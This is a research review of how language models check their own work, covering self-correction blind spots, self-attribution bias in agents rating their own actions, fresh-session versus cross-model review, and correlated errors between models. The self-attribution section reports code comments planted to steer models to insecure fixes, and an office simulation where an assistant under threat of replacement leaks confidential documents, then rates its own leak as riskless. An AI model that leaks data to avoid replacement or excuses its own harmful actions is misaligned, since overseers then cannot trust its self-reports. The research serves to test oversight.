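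Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most instruction-following examples show polished answers, and in five such datasets the typical example contained no words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot fell by 76%. The model also became better at correcting mathematical errors, although hardly any of the examples were mathematical, so it seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

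There is also some evidence from inside the models. While a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations *h* at the end of each error in both positions and averaged the difference:

*d* = average of (*h* with the error in the model's turn − *h* with the error in the user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn should make it treat the error more like one in a user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, this raised the recovery rate from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The rate was 65% when the error was in the user's message, so the adjustment closed only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along *d*, which suggests that it works in some other way. Tsui did this analysis on only two small models.

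The 64.5% from the main test may be much too high for most leading models, which now reason before they answer. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had none.

The other limit comes from natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made and not corrected, and showed each model its own in a user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, and may not have known the right answers to the rest. Tsui calls the figure a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Even so, the low rate suggests that moving the work to a different place in the conversation may not reveal most of its faults. The main test, like other tests with planted errors, left out most of the mistakes that come from the model's own false beliefs.

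### Rating one's own actions

Agents increasingly check their own actions before carrying them out. A coding agent, for example, may write a code change and then decide whether it is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Unlike Tsui, they always asked the model for a verdict.

The study compared three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in either of the last two formats than in the baseline. The action stays the same and only its place changes, so this bias differs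 from a judge's preference for its own text over someone else's.

The main experiments used four datasets:

- Fixes for real software faults, which test programs could mark as correct or incorrect. The models rated how likely each fix was to be correct.
- Similar fixes, except that someone had planted comments in the code that steered the model towards insecure solutions. Khullar and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comments.
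- Two hundred scenes of computer use, such as phishing emails and fake technical support, with actions that the models had not generated themselves.
- An office simulation in which an email assistant, under threat of replacement, could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

For the software fixes, the most useful measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A rater that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Khullar and colleagues report 0.99 for the baseline, 0.92 for the previous-turn format and 0.89 for the same-turn format. The ratings were therefore in the wrong order for about 1 pair in 100 in the baseline, and for 8 and 11 pairs in 100 when the models rated fixes in their own turns.

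The 0.99 may not have come from the same rater as the other two numbers. One passage attributes it to models rating their own fixes in a new context. Another gives 0.99 for ratings of work from a different source, and the accompanying figure compares GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's fixes. If Sonnet produced the baseline, part of the gap may be due to the change of rater rather than the change of format. The 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a rater that can only read a fix, not run it.

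A different experiment gives firmer evidence because it compares the same rater across formats. Every model rated every model's fixes in both the baseline format and the previous-turn format. Ratings rose most from the first format to the second when models rated their own work.

The bias raised the ratings of incorrect fixes more than those of correct ones, so the two sets of ratings now overlap more. The designer can't undo this by raising the pass mark, as they could if every rating had risen by the same amount.

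In one setting with the dataset of insecure fixes, models were five times as likely to approve a fix when it appeared as their own work. All the fixes had a security hole by design, so the extra approvals were mistakes. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Shifts of this kind in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

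Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. Khullar and colleagues kept the insecure fix in a user's message and said either that the model itself had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. A designer therefore can't expect to remove the bias by crediting the work to someone else. Telling a reviewer in a new session who wrote the work probably does little harm either.

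The bias was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it often vanished when researchers placed another model's work in its turn of the conversation. That seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where errors the model had not written produced a large effect. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves without being asked to check, and they rarely did, no matter who had written the error. Khullar and colleagues asked their models for a rating, so the lack of a prompt to check can't explain the faults those models missed.

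Testing a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples can miss much of its bias toward its own work, because the agent didn't write the examples. A developer may well use a fixed set because it is convenient and repeatable, but the results can make the agent look more reliable than it will be in use. To measure the bias, the developer has to have the agent produce the work and then review it.

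Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent effect on its bias toward its own work. Reasoning models may therefore catch an arithmetic slip in their own text, as Tsui found, but still rate their finished work too leniently.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they note that the effect in long sessions with many steps is unknown. They also don't know what causes the effect. They liken it to commitment bias in people, who tend to stick with a failing plan because they started it, but similar results don't show a similar cause. They suggest a simple remedy, having the model judge the action and the record of what led to it in a new context.

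### The first comparison with a new session

In the *Cross-Context Review* experiment, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 10 programs, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and review them either in the original conversation or in a new session. In the first of three runs, the reviews had an F1 score of 37.2% in the new session and 25.7% in the original conversation. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), but it was not when Song later reanalysed the runs together. The new-session reviews were also in English, while those in the original conversation were in Korean, the language of the work. This may have helped the new session, because the model may reason better in English, or hurt it, because the scoring program matched the findings against Korean descriptions of the errors.

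The experiment still indicates what review in the same conversation finds. On average, the reviewer found 1.4 of the five errors in each piece and made 4.2 criticisms that matched none of them. It caught half of the factual errors and about a third of the contradictions. It did worse on omissions (20%), passages that readers might misunderstand (18%) and advice that would not work in its intended setting (18%). This pattern may partly reflect how hard each type of error was to find, because the new session also did best on factual errors and contradictions.

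Song also describes errors that occurred naturally in the paper itself. A session separate from the one that wrote the draft found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. It missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which a later session caught while concentrating on the references. This is an anecdote without a comparison, since nobody reports what the original session would have found. But it does show that changing sessions is a poor way to catch wrong author names, because a model generally has to look a paper up to find out who wrote it, whereas it can detect conflicting numbers from the text alone.

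### When self-checking helps

Outside information is the most dependable way to help a model correct its own work. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers when they get reliable feedback from a tool. A model that has written a program can run it and read the error message, and it can check factual claims with a search engine. These tools add evidence the model did not produce, so it no longer has to find the fault by rereading its own work.

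Some reported gains from tools are less impressive than they look. If a model can search the web only when it reviews an answer, the improvement may come from the search rather than the review, and the model could have searched before answering. Running code is different, because the model has to write the code before it can be run.

Self-checking can also work without tools if the answer is much easier to check than to produce. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a request to list politicians born in New York. The model may include a few wrong names, but it can then check each one by recalling where that person was born. Checking whether a sentence contains five required words is easier still. Most work that people want reviewed is harder to check. A reviewer going through a report line by line, for instance, can't establish whether it has left out an important consideration.

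A model can also be trained to review its own work. Saunders and colleagues' self-critiquing model, which helped people find flaws, learned from around 100,000 examples of human feedback, and other projects of that period used even more. Companies have since turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result and can teach it to notice and repair its mistakes along the way. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Tsui used only 5,306 examples, but they mainly taught a model to act on knowledge it already had. They would presumably do little for errors that the model cannot recognise in any context.

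The type of question matters too. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge, in a separate prompt, whether their answers were correct. Phalod measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to "True" and compared this with a baseline that needs no second prompt, the length-adjusted probability the model had originally given its chosen answer.

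On a set of difficult science questions, the check raised AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. For the much smaller TinyLlama it fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Choosing at random which answers to trust would have worked better than using that check. The position of the answer can't explain this, because the check took place outside the original exchange. More likely, the misconception that produced the wrong answer was still present in the model when it checked that answer.

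Even a check that works has to justify the extra computation it takes. On TruthfulQA, the same first-pass probability without the adjustment for length was often a better guide than the check, and it required no extra calls to the model. Kamoi and colleagues make a similar point about self-correction in general. Reviewing and revising an answer takes extra calls, which the designer could instead use to ask the original question several times and take the most common answer. Many of the studies Kamoi and colleagues surveyed did not compare the two approaches.

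## A fresh copy or a different model as critic

If the original conversation makes a model too lenient with its own work, a designer can paste the work into a new session with the same model or send it to another developer's model. The other developer's model may find mistakes that any copy of the first model would repeat. But using it means dealing with a second supplier, and it may be a worse critic, so it has to find enough extra faults to justify the switch.

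### Ten kinds of review

Song compared the two options in October 2026, using the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from the earlier *Cross-Context Review* experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces, and it reviewed them under four conditions: in the original conversation, a second time in that conversation, in a new session, and in a new session that also contained the original request. Three outside models reviewed them with and without the request: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Each of these ten conditions covered every piece three times, for 900 sessions in total. Song left out the 14 that failed and one run of 30 with doubtful records.

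| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original conversation | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
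| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in original conversation | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

All of these scores are low. Even GPT-5.4 found fewer than two of the five errors in a typical piece, and about 70% of its criticisms matched none of the five.

Song compared each condition with the fresh-context review, in which a fresh copy worked in a new session without the request, and adjusted for making nine comparisons. Only the second review in the original conversation differed significantly (*p* = 0.011). Neither GPT-5.4's 3.7-point lead over the fresh copy nor the fresh copy's 1.5-point lead over a single review in the original conversation was significant. The test used only 30 pieces, so these results don't show that the reviewers are equally good.

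The fresh copy's large lead over a single review in the original conversation came from the first of the three runs. In the second and third, the fresh copy scored 25.0% and 23.7%, against 28.6% and 19.4% for review in the original conversation. Song excluded the run that scored 19.4%. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of faults appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody can confirm that the model produced them. The fresh copy's lead is statistically significant only if that run is included (*p* = 0.043).

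A new session also doesn't seem to change which errors Claude finds. Reviews in the new session and in the original conversation overlapped by 59.9% on average, while two reviews in new sessions overlapped by 52.2%.

The one significant result may partly reflect the prompt for the second review, which asked Claude to concentrate on parts it had not already criticised. If the first review had found the easiest errors, a second list that avoided them would score worse. A user would care more about what both reviews found together. In the first run, the two reviews in the original conversation together found 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh-context reviews together found between 45 and 64, depending on which two of the three runs are paired. So two fresh sessions may well be better than two reviews in one conversation, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

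It is unclear whether the reviewer should see the original request. Claude and both Gemini models scored slightly higher without it, perhaps because they judged the piece itself instead of checking it against the instructions. GPT-5.4's overall score barely changed, but without the request its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts.

### Kinds of work and kinds of error

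The averages also hide a difference between code and documents. The next table gives F1 scores for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Claude, new session | GPT-5.4, with request | GPT-5.4, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

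On code, the fresh copy scored highest because it raised fewer false alarms, although GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%). Song suggests that Claude reviews its own code well because the reviewer has the same programming habits as the copy that wrote the code, but didn't test this.

The tutorials provide the best evidence in the experiment for using a different model. All six outside conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while Claude's four scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than the fresh copy overall, beat it on the tutorials. It's hard to attribute that to Flash being the stronger model.

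The gap could, however, be due to the scoring program. The program gave a finding three points for the right line number, up to four for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match. Reviewers could give either a line number or a section name. The right line number was therefore enough for a match, whereas a reviewer that named a section needed half of the keywords, or a quarter of them and the right type. If Claude tended to name sections in tutorials and the other models tended to give line numbers, some of the gap would come from the format. Song did not measure whether the program treated the reviewers' styles equally.

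The next table shows the share of each type of error that the reviewers found. The outside models saw the request, but the fresh copy did not.

| Type of error | Claude, new session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Contradictions | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Passages a reader might misunderstand | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
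| Advice unsuited to its setting | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Omissions | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Only GPT-5.4 did clearly better than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it, and Gemini Flash did worse. This looks more like a difference in skill, because both Gemini models should also have beaten Claude if coming from another developer mattered most. None of the reviewers was much good at noticing omissions.

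### False alarms from the reviewer's own ignorance

An outside model may report a fault that isn't there because it doesn't know something the author knows. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) to such gaps. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature of Claude's did not exist. Some of the pieces were about such tools, including a script that explained CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A model from another company may have seen little about that file in training.

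The share was highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 13% of its false alarms when it saw the request, and was 9% for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not validate the result. Giving the reviewer the relevant documentation would presumably prevent many of them. A fresh copy may make the opposite mistake and accept a feature that the author invented.

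### Pairing the author with an outsider

A designer can combine reviews from different models. In Song's main positive result, one fresh-context review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was significant (*p* = 0.006, 95% CI 6.7 to 22.0 points). None of the four reviews included the request.

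But this doesn't show that the gain came from using a *different* model, because GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer. Its run alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews found together, while the best of Claude's three runs found 56.

On the 29 pieces where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), and the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%). The difference of 4.1 points was not significant (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). A team could therefore have gained about 10 of the 14 points by replacing Claude with a second GPT-5.4 review.

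Using two different models may still have helped. If it made no difference, you'd expect the mixed pair to find around 47% or 48% of the errors, more than two Claude reviews and fewer than two GPT-5.4 reviews. It found more than either. However, that pair included Claude's best run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the low end is well below the result for two GPT-5.4 reviews.

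A third reviewer added very little. When Song included a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the total rose from 85 errors to 87.

Planted errors may also understate what a different model can add. Song partly checked this on natural errors using ReaLMistake, a public collection of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, 649 of which contained errors. In one design, the model that had written an answer judged it twice, with differently worded prompts. In the other, a review by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of those two reviews. The mixed pair's recall was only 0.5 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

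That average combines a gain on GPT-4's answers with a loss on Llama's. In both cases, false alarms moved in the same direction as recall, so Claude 3 Opus may simply have been readier than the other critics to say "error" about GPT-4's answers and "no error" about Llama's. Because the models are old and the reviewers only had to answer yes or no, Song does not take the check as confirming or contradicting the main result.

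In another small test, the models reviewed 12 news articles in which PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had identified 43 errors. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, a fresh copy of Claude 55.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.2%. GPT-5.4 and Claude together found 86.0%, but that took six reviews of each article instead of three. In every condition, at least 84% of the criticisms were false alarms.

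### How far to trust these figures

Song's study is a single-author preprint that has not been through peer review, although an outside reader publicly reviewed the first version and prompted some additions. Claude wrote the pieces, planted the errors, reviewed its own work, and later helped write the analysis code and much of the paper. All the pieces were in Korean, and nobody has repeated the experiment in another language.

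The records of Claude's reviews are the weakest part of the experiment. They contain no raw model output, because the session that ran the experiment copied the findings into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified, which is fair, and the comparison between a fresh copy and an outsider depends on those runs.

A different doubt about GPT-5.4 is that it might have been able to read the list of planted errors. It ran inside a coding tool that can open files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the list. Song discloses all of these problems, and they are a good reason to repeat the experiment before spending much money based on its results.

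### Checking answers

Using problems with definite answers avoids having to match criticisms to errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. One model answered a problem. A verifier then saw the problem and the answer, and was told to judge whether the answer was correct, as a teacher would mark a student's work. The verifier was either the same model, another model from its family, or a model from a different family.

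Even when a model checked itself, it responded to a new prompt, so its check also counts as what this report calls fresh-context review. The comparison therefore changes the model but not whether the critic sees the earlier conversation.

A verifier is useful if you can keep asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the improvement this would bring in the long run:

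verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, TPR the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

precision = *a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR)

Suppose the solver gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones, or 54. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong answers, it accepts 74 in all, and 73% of those are right, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60%. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, it accepts 62, and 87% of those are right, a gain of 27 points. The stricter verifier rejects more answers, so the solver needs more attempts.

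Lu and colleagues prefer gain to accuracy because a verifier that accepted everything would have a gain of zero, even though 60% of its verdicts would be right. They also tested the formula on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, letting the solver try up to ten times. The predicted gains correlated with the real ones, more closely after ten attempts than after three.

The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which were trained in reasoning, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. In the Qwen families, this training made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but reduced the gain from checking their own.

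Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer, so another check has little left to find. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The difference fits their explanation, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

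They also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, as measured by the embedding distance between the two models' solutions to the same problems. Among pairs from different families, more similar pairs tended to have lower gains.

Both findings support using an outside verifier, but part of the pattern may arise because gain depends on the solver's accuracy. The stricter verifier from the example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has a gain of 36 points when the solver is right 30% of the time, 27 points at 60%, and 8 points at 90%. A strong model checking its own answers has little room to improve them, but when it checks other families, some of the solvers are weak. It could therefore show a larger gain on other families' answers even if it spots errors in its own equally well.

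The rate of wrongly accepted answers avoids that problem and also points towards outside verifiers. More accurate solvers tended to accept more of their own wrong answers and slightly fewer from other model families. But a strong model's wrong answers mostly come from hard problems, where errors are harder to spot than on the easy problems a weak model also gets wrong. Roytburg and colleagues made much the same objection to studies of judges that favour their own answers. A fairer test would have two equally accurate models each check both models' wrong answers to the same problems.

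Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions about facts. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. However, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks.

The models in Lu and colleagues' study had at most 72 billion parameters, and all are now well behind the best. The leading models also reason before answering, so self-checking may well bring them small gains too, but the size of those gains could differ.

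### Checking labels

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of data labelling, is less favourable to outside critics. GPT-4o labelled images and short texts, then a critic estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people rechecked the labels it rated most likely to be wrong. The critic was either GPT-4o or one of five other models. In the main versions of the test, the critic saw the item and the label but not GPT-4o's reasoning, so when GPT-4o was the critic, it reviewed its own labels as a fresh copy. The errors were natural ones that GPT-4o had made while labelling.

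GPT-4o answered 940 yes-or-no questions about radiology images and got 283 wrong. Each critic selected 283 of the 940 answers for people to recheck, so a perfect critic would have found every error. GPT-4o found 160 when reviewing its own answers. The five other critics found between 149 and 170, and only Qwen2.5-VL found more than GPT-4o. Random selection would have found 85.

Self-criticism did not do as well on every dataset. The next table shows the results for the radiology questions and three other datasets. The number of errors found is calculated from Lin and colleagues' counts of false alarms. For each dataset, people rechecked as many labels as there were errors.

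| Task | Wrong labels | Found at random | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the best of five other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |
| Emotion in tweets | 586 | 106 | 284 | 287 |
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |
| Car models in photographs | 778 | 74 | 184 | 264 |

On the irony task, GPT-4o was only a little better than chance at finding its own mistakes, and the best outside model found 36% more of them. On the car photographs, the best outside model found 43% more than GPT-4o did. The study doesn't explain why these two tasks differ from the others.

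The last column overstates how well outside critics do, because it shows the best of five after the results were in, whereas a designer has to choose beforehand. On the car photographs, Lin and colleagues also scored the critics across every possible amount of human checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best outsider, scored 70.9 and the fresh copy of GPT-4o scored 60.6, but the other four outsiders scored between 53.2 and 57.5. A designer who picked an outsider at random would have had an 80% chance of doing worse than with a fresh copy.

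When the results are this close, a designer can choose the critic by cost. Lin and colleagues estimated that, for 50,000 images, criticism by GPT-4o would cost $100 through OpenAI's service, while renting the hardware to run Qwen2.5-VL would cost about $2,000. The difference reflects the price of renting hardware more than the price of outside critics in general, since a designer could buy access to another developer's model through a similar service.

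### Difference and strength

Most of these comparisons change both the critic's origin and its skill. Their effects can be hard to separate even when the designer knows about the problem, because a critic's skill may vary from one kind of work to another.

Comparing two outside models shows how much skill alone can matter. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when both saw the request, more than double its lead over the fresh copy of Claude. The evidence is not firm, since the *p*-value was 0.020 without the failed sessions and 0.071 when they counted as reviews that found nothing, both before adjustment for multiple comparisons. Still, the result suggests that replacing a fresh copy with a cheap outside model is unwise unless the designer has tested that model on the task.

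Training can also improve a critic that shares much of its background with the model it criticises. CriticGPT, the bug-finding model that McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, belonged to the same GPT-4 family as the ChatGPT models whose code it reviewed, but it had its own weights and a lot of practice at finding bugs. Programmers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's. This result doesn't show how an equally practised critic from another developer would have done.

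Lin and colleagues noticed that models that labelled well also tended to criticise well. Across their six datasets, the most efficient critic was consistently the second-best labeller, behind GPT-4o or whichever model had done the labelling. They therefore recommend having people label a small sample, ranking the available models by their accuracy on it, and using the best as the author and the second-best as the critic. The critic is then both good and different from the author. They derived this rule from the same datasets that support it, and all of those were classification tasks, so a team that wants a critic for reports or code should first compare the second-best model with a fresh copy of the best one.

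## Errors that different models both miss

In the experiment that paired a fresh copy of Claude with GPT-5.4, 65 of the 150 planted errors were missed by both reviewers. That is more than the roughly 54 expected if the models had missed errors independently, even though competing companies built them.

Competing models can miss the same errors partly because they are built in similar ways. Developers train them on much of the same public internet text, so a popular mistake can end up in all of them. Their network designs are similar, and so are the later stages of training, in which people or other models rate their answers. A developer may also train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation, which can pass on the other model's errors along with its knowledge. Some errors are also hard for any reviewer to catch, however it was trained.

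### How much a shared miss costs

Suppose each of two critics misses a share *q* of the errors, and their misses have correlation *c*. This is 0 if the critics miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Then

share missed by both = *q*² + *c* × *q*(1 − *q*)

If each critic misses 60%, the results are:

| Correlation *c* | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
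| 0 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

One critic alone finds 40%, so the second adds 24 points at a correlation of 0 and only 12 at a correlation of 0.5.

Real critics rarely miss equal shares. If they miss *q*₁ and *q*₂, and both miss *m*, the correlation is

*c* = (*m* − *q*₁*q*₂) / √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Of the 150 errors in Song's data, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The correlation between their misses, *c*, is about 0.31. Two runs of Claude found 37 and 29 errors, 45 different ones in total, which gives a *c* of about 0.54. Changing the model seems to have lowered the correlation but left it well above zero. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, so neither is precise.

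Differences in difficulty alone can make *c* positive, so a positive *c* doesn't prove that two models have the same blind spots. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each critic misses 30% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, and within each half the critics miss errors independently. Each critic then misses 60% of all errors. Both miss 9% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, which is 45% of the total, so *c* is 0.375. In general, if difficulty is the only cause, *c* is the variance of the miss rate across errors divided by *q*(1 − *q*).

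Song found that the pairs fell short of independence even within individual pieces of work, so differences in difficulty between pieces can't fully explain the shortfall. But errors within the same piece can also differ in difficulty.

The reason both models miss an error matters mainly for choosing a remedy, as it does with judges that favour their own answers. If the error is hard to detect, a stronger critic may catch it. Adding more models won't help if they have all learned the same falsehood.

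Software engineers have dealt with the problem of shared errors for decades. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents and a million test inputs. On 429 of the inputs, more than one version failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

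### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two models can both be wrong about a fact and still disagree. If one model writes a wrong date, a critic model that has learned the same date will miss the error, but one that has learned a different wrong date will probably flag it, and someone will look the date up.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and estimated by regression how the rate varied with the models' developer, architecture and accuracy.

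| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | not estimated | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being more accurate than average, by one standard deviation | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

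On HELM, accuracy had a much larger effect on how similar two models' errors were than sharing a developer did. A designer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

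Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one, comparing a pair's agreement on wrong answers with how often the other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. An error that all the models share therefore doesn't count toward a pair's excess agreement.

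Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance predicts.

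One study used CAPA, a measure of how similar models' errors are, to examine nine judges marking free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models with errors more like its own, including models from other families, even after adjustment for their accuracy. Using a judge from another company may therefore not remove the bias if its errors resemble the target's.

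Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small models, and the larger models improved more when the two made less similar errors. This relationship was much weaker after adjusting for the gap in accuracy (the correlation with similarity went from −0.85 to −0.35). Some questions were answered correctly by the small model but incorrectly by a large model that had been trained on the correct answers. A large model trained on the small model's labels instead got 42% of these questions right. So a weaker model can supply correct answers that a stronger one misses, which is encouraging for anyone considering a weaker critic.

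They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably wasn't the main reason for the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Forecasts, estimates and votes

Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) instead asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, where yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs.

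The questions had already resolved, some as early as 2019, so the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without these questions, the correlation was 0.78, but this test would miss a question whose outcome was in the training data of only one or two of the models.

A bigger difficulty is that chance affects all the forecasters' errors in the same way. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and three forecasters put it at 25%, 30% and 35%. If it happens, all three are too low by about 70 points, and if it doesn't, all three are too high by about 30. Their errors will be highly correlated even though each forecast is within 5 points of the true chance. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those come from earlier research on other questions. The 0.77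 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share false beliefs. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average.

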